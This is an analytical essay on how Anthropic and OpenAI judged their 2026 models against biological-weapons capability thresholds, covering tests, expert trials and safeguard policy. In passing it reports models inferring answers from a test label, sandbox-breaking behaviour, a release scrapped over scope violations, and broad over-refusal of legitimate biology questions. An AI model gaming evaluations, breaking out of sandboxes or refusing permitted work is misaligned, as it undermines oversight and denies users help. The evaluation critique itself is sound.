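Once a developer treats a model as having reached the lower threshold, it no longer has to say which results would have ruled that in or out. In April 2025, OpenAI did not make clear why o3's strong scores did not put it at High. Three months later, it took the cautious step of treating ChatGPT agent as High, which made the question much less urgent, even though OpenAI had not answered it.

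The missing explanation still matters because how good the safeguards need to be depends on how much help the model could give if they failed. "We cannot rule it out" could mean anything from a slight chance of modest help to near certainty of a great deal of help. The developer also still has to judge the capabilities of its other models, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.

In its decision on Opus 4, Anthropic also claimed that the model did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its policy still had no public definition. Without one, readers could not check whether a model fell short of ASL-4.

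Anthropic's reply is that it was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch, and that it withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging the misuse it was trying to prevent. The risk of misuse is a good reason to leave out which steps of an attack worry it most, but a weaker reason for not saying what result would have changed its mind, which it could express as a score or a level of uplift. Anthropic did publish the results of its planning trials, and in September 2025 it explained at some length why it took the risk seriously. OpenAI had SecureBio test ChatGPT agent independently. Both companies published plenty of results but said much less about how they reasoned from them.

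### Does precaution restrict too much?

An anonymous biologist makes the opposite complaint in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The biologist says this stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. He or she argues that every technology has harmful uses, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that its dangers are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist thinks Anthropic hasn't shown this, because outsiders can't see the questions, the models' answers or the grading in its weapons tests.

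Because the private tests were unavailable, the writer examined BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics benchmark that Anthropic had made available to outsiders, and reported several errors. One question was which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The writer questioned why anyone should trust the work Anthropic doesn't show if the work it does show is this careless.

This evidence is only indirect, because BioMysteryBench doesn't test for weapons risk and different people may have written the private tests. The writer spent about an hour on the first look, did not check every question and admits that some of the criticisms may be wrong. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in how they spend their money. But the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on these points. A restriction that affects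 every biologist who uses the model should have more public evidence behind it than a list of scores on tests that outsiders can't inspect.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said it had known the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users, but that a narrower classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argued that peaceful and harmful biology can look alike, since making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. An attacker can use this similarity to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

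In the same post, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. (A fallback passes the question to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, so the user still gets some help.) If the new classifier catches the dangerous requests that the old one did, as Anthropic says it generally does, roughly 85% of the original fallbacks were unnecessary. That supports both the biologists' complaint about the launch and Anthropic's claim that the breadth was temporary. Anthropic did not publish the assessments behind its statement about uplift, so the objection about evidence still applies.

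Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It promises vetted researchers fuller access, and already offers some life scientists its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards. Each exemption makes the model more useful to scientists but makes safety depend more on vetting, which was also the only barrier between an attacker and the contractor platforms.

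## How does Anthropic argue that its models stay below the higher threshold?

Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block most biology research. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The company treats both as past CB-1, its lower threshold. It has also judged three versions in a row (Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November) to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic makes its case across two risk reports and several model reports. In outline, it goes like this:

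1. The likeliest developer of a novel weapon is a well-resourced team, not a lone novice.
2. Such a team can get money, equipment and trained biologists, but it struggles to recruit one of the few people in the world with the necessary expertise.
3. A model crosses the threshold if the team can use it in place of that specialist.
4. The specialist would contribute original ideas, good judgement about which to pursue, and reliable technical advice.
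5. The model is weak in all these areas.

Anthropic wrote the second and third steps into the threshold only in May 2026. Its earlier argument was looser.

### The February argument

In its February risk report, Anthropic was mainly concerned with moderately well-resourced weapons programmes. International agreements prohibit these, but Anthropic cited US government evidence that some exist in secret. It compared AI's role in such a programme to that of a team of world-class experts who help to generate hypotheses and to design and refine a weapon. For a catastrophe to follow, someone would have to try to develop a weapon more dangerous than any before it, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

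Anthropic said the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, had limited capabilities. But it had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most to a weapons programme, so it presented its tests only as general indications.

| Evidence | Reference point | Result for Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on creative engineering of harmless organisms | PhD scientists: 0.14 | 0.603 |
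| Six short computational tasks on pathogens | A lower and an upper mark for each task | Above the lower mark on six, above the upper on three |
| Basic bioinformatics | Human experts: 0.623 | 0.732 (measured on Opus 4.5) |
| BioMysteryBench (hard bioinformatics problems) | Humans: 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Virology planning trial with PhD-level experts | Ruled out at an average of 1.8 or more critical failures | 5.6 |
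| Creative biology trial with PhD-level experts | No numerical mark | No example concerned every expert, but some concerned some of them |
| Expert red-teaming over two days | No numerical mark | Useful for speed and breadth, not consistently original |

The models beat the human reference score on all three automated tests that had one. The verdict therefore depended on the last three rows, where people worked with the model. Only the virology trial had a numerical criterion for ruling the capability out, and the result met it easily. (The figure may belong to the older Opus 4.5, since the third-party summary of the Mythos Preview report gives a higher one for Opus 4.6, but either is well above 1.8.)

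The creative biology trial is weaker evidence because requiring unanimous concern before raising an alarm makes it easy to miss a dangerous plan. If five experts each had an independent 80% chance of recognising a dangerous plan, all five would recognise it only about a third of the time.

Anthropic had also removed some training data to make Opus 4.6 less capable in this area. It accepted that a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly restore the lost capability through fine-tuning. The tests may therefore have measured some weakness that such an attacker could reverse.

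### Did the new wording narrow the threshold?

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 and lists the revision in its August risk report among its policy changes since February.

| | February 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the model helps | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| How much it helps | It can "significantly help" them make and deploy the weapon | It can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, from design to dissemination |
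| How much harm the weapon could do | Far more than COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19 or more |

The third change makes the threshold easier to reach, since less destructive weapons now count, while the other two make it harder. Mowshowitz objects to the second change because the new version covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce expertise and leaves out other ways it might help.

Anthropic gives a reason for the change in the definition, where it describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. If that is right, a team without the specialist would remain stuck however much the model helped with other tasks. The new wording is also easier to test, because experts can at least judge whether a model's advice is as good as a leading specialist's. Under the old wording, almost any good research tool could "significantly help" an expert team,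 including a search engine for scientific papers.

But Mowshowitz's objection holds for a team that already has its specialist. Suppose a secret state programme employs a specialist, and a model cuts the work from five years to one year. The model would have significantly helped the programme without substituting for anyone. Anthropic had such programmes in mind in February, so the case is plausible.

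The objection is weaker for a team that lacks the specialist. The new definition counts anything the team achieves with the model that would otherwise have required the specialist. If the team succeeded because the model tested thousands of mediocre designs, that would presumably count, even though no human expert works that way.

The rewording mattered almost immediately because Anthropic's view of what its models could do had changed. In February, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors developing novel weapons. In June, about two weeks after the revision, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly accepted in its August risk report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift, but still concluded that they do not meet the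 new threshold.

Anthropic would have found it hard to rule out that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold. We can't be sure that it would have, because the old threshold required weapons far worse than COVID-19 and Anthropic didn't specify the weapon in its sentence about uplift. Anthropic did acknowledge that its verdict on Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it tightened the safeguards instead of using the verdict to relax them.

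### The automated tests on Mythos 5.1

The Mythos 5.1 report contains a much fuller argument than the February risk report. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on the two automated CB-2 tests. Both test how a biological sequence relates to its function, and both use unpublished data, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

In the first task, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but no description of the experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Before the comparison, Anthropic set two marks, the 75th percentile of these people's results and the best result.

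Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on both parts of the task. Its average on prediction was also above the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that job market.

The second test uses the protein shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model is given 1,000 modified versions of the shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble properly. Anthropic used the performance of ESM-2, a specialised protein model applied in a simple way, as the score to beat. Mythos 5.1 beat it by reasoning alone, with no protein model and no training data. There was no human score for comparison.

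Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design novel sequences. Because Mythos 5.1 did well, Anthropic can no longer cite the tests as evidence that the model is below the threshold, but they are too narrow to show that it is above. Anthropic had already used both tests for Opus 4.8 in May, so neither was a new, harder test built for a stronger model.

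### What experts could do with the model

Mythos 5.1 had passed the automated tests, so the verdict depended on human evaluators. They mostly tested an earlier "helpful-only" version, because refusals would have lowered the results. Specialists worked with it on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

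The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave the model a 3, which means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the rating closest to what the threshold describes. Anthropic does not say how many ratings of 4 would change its verdict, or what it would do if one chemist gave a 4 and another a 0.

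Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower, although it did slightly better on the automated tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model report, assumes that the newer model is more dangerous despite these ratings. If so, the ratings aren't sensitive enough to detect modest progress. Anthropic gives another possible reason for the ratings, that the helpful-only version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one.

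Experts rated most of the scenarios they produced with the model as feasible. Anthropic also tested the model with less specialised users for the first time, asking its own science fellows to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to their designs, but reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The fellows also needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. The difference between the two groups' plans supports Anthropic's view that much of the expertise in the experts' plans came from the experts themselves.

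### The exercise closest to the threshold

A planning exercise with a peaceful goal tested substitution more directly. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to devise a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

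If the model can replace a specialist, the general teams should do about as well as the specialist teams. The specialist teams scored only slightly higher, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. The best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

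That result counts against Anthropic's verdict more than any other in the report, but it has limits. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is only their impression. There were only five teams, so one unusually good generalist could have changed the result. The specialists were also probably not the world-leading ones the threshold describes, of whom there may be only a few hundred. And matching a specialist on a 16-hour plan falls short of the threshold, which is about replacing a world-leading one through the whole development of a weapon.

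The specialists still had one advantage, because they noticed minor technical problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and could direct the model to alternatives.

### The weaknesses Anthropic considers disqualifying

Anthropic names four weaknesses that keep Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It had already relied on two of them for Mythos 5.

The first is a lack of original ideas. The model recombined and extended published knowledge, but reviewers rarely considered its approaches new. It tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. Both specialists and generalists said it did not give them new ideas.

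The second is poor strategic judgement. The model builds on whatever the user proposes, so it answers weak questions poorly. It starts with optimistic plans and plays down obstacles until challenged, and it overlooks how errors accumulate over a long project. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since Anthropic's fellows found that the model did challenge weak ideas and helped them tell good ideas from bad ones.

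Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 found two more weaknesses. The model sometimes misreports what a scientific paper found, and it gives technical estimates with too much confidence. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Some plans ignored users' stated limits on laboratory space and staff.

A competent team could probably deal with some of these problems, for example by looking up a paper or noticing that a plan needs more staff than it has. But Anthropic argues that weapons research is open-ended and hard to verify. If a team can't tell a good estimate from a bad one without months of work, a confident mistake could set the project back badly. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the team would have to trust the model without checking.

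Anthropic reports that gaps in the model's ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort, while better prompts and tools somewhat reduce its other problems. The conclusion that the model stays below the higher threshold therefore relies heavily on the assumption that a team would need original ideas from it, which might not be true of a team that already had an idea and wanted help carrying it out.

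These weaknesses can also disappear quickly. In February, red-teamers complained that Opus 4.6 invented citations. By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 almost never did, and the problem was now that it misreported real papers. Anthropic did not publish in advance a list of weaknesses that would disqualify a model, or say which ones a future model would have to lose before it crossed the threshold. A developer that lists weaknesses only after testing will probably always find some.

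Anthropic says that its doubts about the helpful-only version "modestly reduce" its confidence in the assessment of Mythos 5.1, but it gives no probability that its conclusion is wrong.

### An outside review of the verdict

The outside reviewers who examined the Mythos 5.1 verdict in September 2026 agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they had three main criticisms of how Anthropic reached this conclusion.

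The reviewers' first concern was that Anthropic relied on so few experts. The chemists' scores, for example, were 3, 3 and 0. The median is 3 and the average is 2, but replacing one chemist could change either. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests.

The reviewers' second point was that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), which would cost $50 at the public price for Fable 5.1. The humans had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist is paid $150 to $250 an hour. Those prices alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, but the model also had a graphics processor, which adds to its cost.

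Some evidence suggests that a larger budget would have helped. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two million tokens, 24 hours and reports from eight earlier attempts by another model, and its results improved on every measure. Those reports may account for much of the improvement, so the effect of the budget alone is unclear. A higher score wouldn't necessarily have changed the verdict, since Anthropic was already treating success on this test as insufficient.

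The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of independent assessment. Anthropic had let outside parties examine a version of the model for other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but had disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Frontier Design Group's exercise doesn't meet this need, because the group ran one test and did not assess the overall verdict. The reviewers suggested that a third party should at least examine the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. This request seems modest, since the published evidence consists largely of short summaries of experts' opinions.

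Anthropic does not appear to have responded to the review publicly. Some of what it did for the next model partly addresses the criticisms, though the review may not have been the reason.

### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic launched the next version on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article mentions them in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model, so it isn't evidence that any of them independently assessed the CB-2 verdict.

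Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from a larger version of the planning exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

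The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, the teams using Mythos 5.2 did 120 hours of work in 16 hours, which is 7.5 times as fast. Teams using Opus 5.5 would have been about four times as fast, if they had the same time. No group worked without the model, so these speedups rest on the graders' estimates. But the February wording would have covered help that greatly speeds up the work, and the current wording may not.

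Other results support Anthropic's verdict. No plan in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated plan, so expertise still seemed to help. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were, and it cited papers that were only superficially related to the problem.

Scores on design tests are still rising. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind to a target, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off.

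Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he doubts that Anthropic's method will detect this in advance. His concern is reasonable, because the exercises measure what a few dozen people achieve in two days, shortly before launch, while a weapons programme could spend a year learning which of the model's suggestions to ignore.

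### Evidence from real misuse

Records of misuse could in principle be used to check these verdicts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include biological misuse. According to the Associated Press, unnamed actors tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

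These cases are evidence that some people try to use AI models for dangerous biology, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the model could have helped them. Anthropic intervened, so nobody knows whether the attempts would have succeeded, and there is no comparison group to show what the same people could have done with the internet alone.

The cases are also of little use for judging the Mythos-class models, because the people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The lack of other cases could easily be because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and blocked most biology work on Fable, and because the models were available for only part of the period.

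### Should there be a warning level between the thresholds?

Anthropic's safeguards no longer follow its two thresholds very closely. In February it had not yet extended its classifiers to cover novel weapons, and it was unsure whether the added safety would justify hindering useful life sciences research. By June it was restricting legitimate biology work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had judged that neither model crossed CB-2. It did the same for Mythos 5.1, which therefore has stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5 but the same formal designation.

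When Anthropic explained the restrictions on Fable 5, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states are the actors in the CB-2 threat model, so Anthropic was already protecting against that threat while maintaining that its models had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

A June 2026 essay, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that developers should make this practice explicit. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks in weapons development. Each level could trigger a protective measure before a model could fully replace a specialist.

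For example, a developer could decide in advance to restrict the model's help with advanced biology once teams of generalists using the model matched teams of specialists on a harmless task. The crop-disease exercise would arguably have met that condition. Currently, the result is one consideration among many, and no published rule ties it to a safeguard.

A warning level would also lower the standard of proof. To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, Anthropic needs evidence that the model can replace a world-leading specialist. That evidence is very hard to obtain safely, and when it is incomplete, Anthropic is likely to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Evidence that a model greatly helps with one difficult step is easier to get, and a developer could act on it without claiming more than it knows.

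Under the proposal, developers would still have to use their judgement to choose the bottlenecks, and they might not want to publish which ones worried them most. They could also reword a warning level under commercial pressure, as they can reword a threshold. A warning level set too low would bring back the broad restrictions that frustrated biologists when Fable 5 launched.

But Anthropic already tightens and loosens safeguards in this middle ground. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did in early testing, and Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, since many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. But without a published warning level, outsiders can't check whether the remaining restrictions still match what the model can do, so they have to trust Anthropic's judgement about the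 safeguards as well as the threshold.

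## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers argue it?

Anthropic's claim that a model is below CB-2 depends mostly on what experts thought of the model's help, while OpenAI bases its equivalent claim mostly on test scores. In its 2026 reports, OpenAI names the skills it thinks an attacker would still lack, tests its models on some of them, and publishes the scores that would have worried it. Readers can therefore check OpenAI's argument, and find its gaps, more easily than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less that readers can check.

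### GPT-5.6 and the two bottlenecks

In its GPT-5.6 report of July 2026, OpenAI starts with a hypothesis about each threshold. It thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory knowledge, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so it used four troubleshooting tests for the High threshold. It thinks designing a novel pathogen is an important obstacle for experts who want a new weapon, so it used three biological design tests for the Critical threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a sign of the capability.

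The models passed three of the four troubleshooting thresholds:

- On SecureBio's virology questions, Sol scored 55.5%. The threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores.
- On TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored 48.0% against a threshold of 36.4%.
- On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Terra scored 84.1% against a threshold of 80%, once OpenAI had counted refusals as correct answers.
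- On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Sol scored 43.5% and missed the threshold of 54%.

As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat all three models as High. It did the same for the new versions of Sol and Luna released in August, according to its report on that update. But it adds that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change the conclusion, so it hasn't ruled out that the models are less useful to novices than their scores suggest.

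In 2025, o3 also beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI rated it below High. Three out of four has now led to both High and below-High ratings, though the comparison is rough because the tests and baselines weren't all the same. OpenAI publishes a threshold for each test but no rule for combining the results.

No model passed any of the three thresholds for Critical. In one test, from Dyno Therapeutics, the model must predict how well altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell will assemble. In another, it must find the one protein among five similar candidates that binds to a target. In the third, it must design DNA sequences that attach strongly to the proteins that control genes.

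OpenAI gives reasons for two of the Critical thresholds, which it set after surveying 20 independent experts. It chose 30% for the binding test because biological experiments are slow and expensive, and errors accumulate from step to step. It expects a model to make a qualitative difference only when its success rate at each step is fairly high. To reach the threshold on the DNA test, a model has to beat a freely available design program 90% of the time, because anyone can already use that program.

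But these reasons support a rule-in score. OpenAI looked for the score at which a model would probably change what experts can do, then treated any lower score as evidence that the model isn't Critical. A model could score somewhat lower and still help an expert a good deal.

Sol fell short of the threshold on the virus-shell test by a margin that a researcher might hardly notice in practice. The score is a rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, while a simple method using the protein model ESM-2 scores 0.288. If the measurements follow a bell curve and a researcher makes only the 10% of variants that rank highest, ESM-2's ranking would give variants that are on average about half a standard deviation better than a typical one. Sol's ranking would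 give variants just under one standard deviation better, and a model at the threshold would give variants just over one standard deviation better.

Anthropic set the pass mark for its version of this test at ESM-2's score, which Mythos 5.1 beat. The two versions differ in that OpenAI supplied 5,000 labelled sequences and Anthropic supplied none. But if OpenAI had also set its pass mark at ESM-2's score, Sol would have passed easily, and OpenAI would have needed another reason for its verdict.

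All seven tests are biological. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it applies the results to the combined biological and chemical category. It therefore has no chemistry test with a threshold to support its claim that a model is below Critical for chemical weapons.

### New tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached the same conclusion two months later for a stronger model, using mostly different evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry but below Critical. (Astra did reach Critical for cyberattack capability.) OpenAI reported two of its three Critical tests for the last time before retiring them, and it introduced three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data.

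The new tests ask the model to predict the results of experiments that scientists have already done:

- How do single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect its function?
- How easily do proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a harmless stand-in virus enter cells, depending on which mammal the cells' receptors come from?
- Which mutations will appear next as a virus that infects bacteria evolves in the laboratory over 30 days?

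| Critical-level test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (better of the versions reported) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virus-shell assembly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function (new) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (new) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (new; lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |
| Protein binding (retiring) | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
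| DNA design (retiring) | 90% | 13.7% | 11.27% |

Astra fell short of every threshold, most of them by a wide margin. It came closest on the virus-shell test, where, oddly, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored 0.528 or 0.529. Perhaps none of these models is any better at the task than the last. Or perhaps measurement noise or something about the set-up stops any model from scoring much higher, in which case the test could miss a more capable one. A reader would need to know the highest score that the data allow.

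The SHP2 result changed more, rising from 0.30 to 0.40 between July and September. Two more gains of that size would reach the threshold. Some of the rise may be chance, since a helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35.

For each new test, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult". It calls its thresholds preliminary and says they come from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the bacterial virus test, it also used a baseline built from patterns in related experiments. It doesn't explain why the SHP2 threshold is 0.60 or how much the experts disagreed. It published the new thresholds together with Astra's scores, so outsiders can't confirm which came first. They can confirm that the virus-shell threshold came first, because the July report already listed it as 0.600. The new thresholds are now public and would work as a kind of pre-registration for later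 models if OpenAI kept them, but it says it expects to change them.

### What was wrong with the retired tests

Astra's score of 0.0% on the protein-binding test is probably weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Exactly one of the five candidates binds in every task, so anyone who knew that could score 20% by picking at random. Because OpenAI didn't tell the models how many candidates bind, the scores of 7.6% and 0.0% probably depend partly on how the models answered without that information, as well as on their understanding of proteins.

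OpenAI found a related problem when it read the transcripts. Some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". This leak would raise scores, so it doesn't undermine a finding that a model scored too low, but it shows that something other than biological skill could affect the result.

The DNA test had a different weakness. Another AI model graded the designs, so a higher score might mean either that the designs were better or only that the model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes. OpenAI concluded that tests based on real laboratory results were more worthwhile.

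OpenAI had cited three tests in July for keeping GPT-5.6 below Critical, and these were two of them, so "0 out of 3" was weaker evidence than it appeared at the time. The July verdict may still be right. OpenAI had started work on replacements before it tested Astra, and it disclosed the flaws when it retired the tests, though it could have left them out.

### What the Critical tests leave out

In the Astra report, OpenAI lists creative ideation as a bottleneck alongside pathogen design. But in all four of its current tests, the model makes predictions about biological molecules or organisms. None of the tests has a threshold for creative ideation, and none covers the second route to Critical, in which a model runs the whole engineering process itself, without an expert.

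This gap matters because some attackers may not need design skill, or may be able to get it from something other than the model. A well-funded team can also use specialised biology software, and OpenAI gives its own models access to such software in the test with the bacterial virus. If that software can do most of the design work, a general model that is weak at design might still help a great deal by running it and interpreting the output. Weakness in design might then not be enough to keep the model below the expert route to Critical, and OpenAI's argument would depend on how well the model and the software do together, which only some of the tests measure.

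SecureBio's tests for OpenAI also gave mixed results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra was the first model SecureBio had seen produce designable proteins within the limits of its task, but it did worse than Sol on World-Class Biology, where OpenAI later corrected Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2%.

The main difficulty in assessing Astra against the High threshold was that it refused more often. It answered 63.33% of the tacit knowledge questions correctly, well below the test's 80% threshold, but scored 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI cautiously used the adjusted score, and so again counted three of four tests above their thresholds, rather than two. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights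 but refuses fewer questions, scored 78.3% without any adjustment.

### GPT-6.2 and the exploratory tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons unrelated to biology. It held back the earlier update largely because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains.

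OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as High in the biological category. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. Taken at face value, these tests show very little progress since September.

But OpenAI also tried some new tests, which cover part of what the earlier reports left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of them.

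Bio-Probe tests whether a model can tell which research ideas will work. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Scarce specialists are valuable for close to the same judgement, because a team that can predict failures wastes less time on them. The test is very small, though. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 52% to 91%, which includes both near-guessing and excellent judgement.

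EUREKA-Bench tests scientific creativity by asking the model to invent and build a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. Both grades are necessary because a model can get a good result by copying a known method, and can easily produce an original method that doesn't work. OpenAI's rationale for the test is that open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for. Any score would be only indirect evidence of this risk, because a model that is inventive about software may still be poor at thinking of new biological threats.

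The third test comes from an outside organisation, Sequitur Research, and measures how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan two stages of checks on the results, a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the simulated instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most attackers would not have.

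Of the three tests, Sequitur's is the closest to OpenAI's second route to Critical, full automation, and according to Mowshowitz it is also the one that showed large improvements. But OpenAI, as Turner quotes it, does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning results on this test, so there was no published way for GPT-6.2's large gain on simulated laboratory work to affect the verdict. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench "exploratory", and the descriptions Turner quotes give no rule-out score for either. A developer has good reason to try a test before setting a threshold, since it may not know what an ordinary score looks like.

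OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that did not refuse requests. They concluded that it "shows weakness" in thinking up biological threats and struggles to combine known concepts into something new. Anthropic's reviewers found similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. But OpenAI told its experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might. The Critical threshold is about what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would presumably ask better questions.

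### Does other evidence fit the verdict?

OpenAI described the same model differently to customers. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. It reports a new high on a test of interpreting real biological data and a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. A reader might reasonably ask why these gains barely appear in the biological risk tests, although a model can improve at science in general without getting better at the particular skills a weapon requires.

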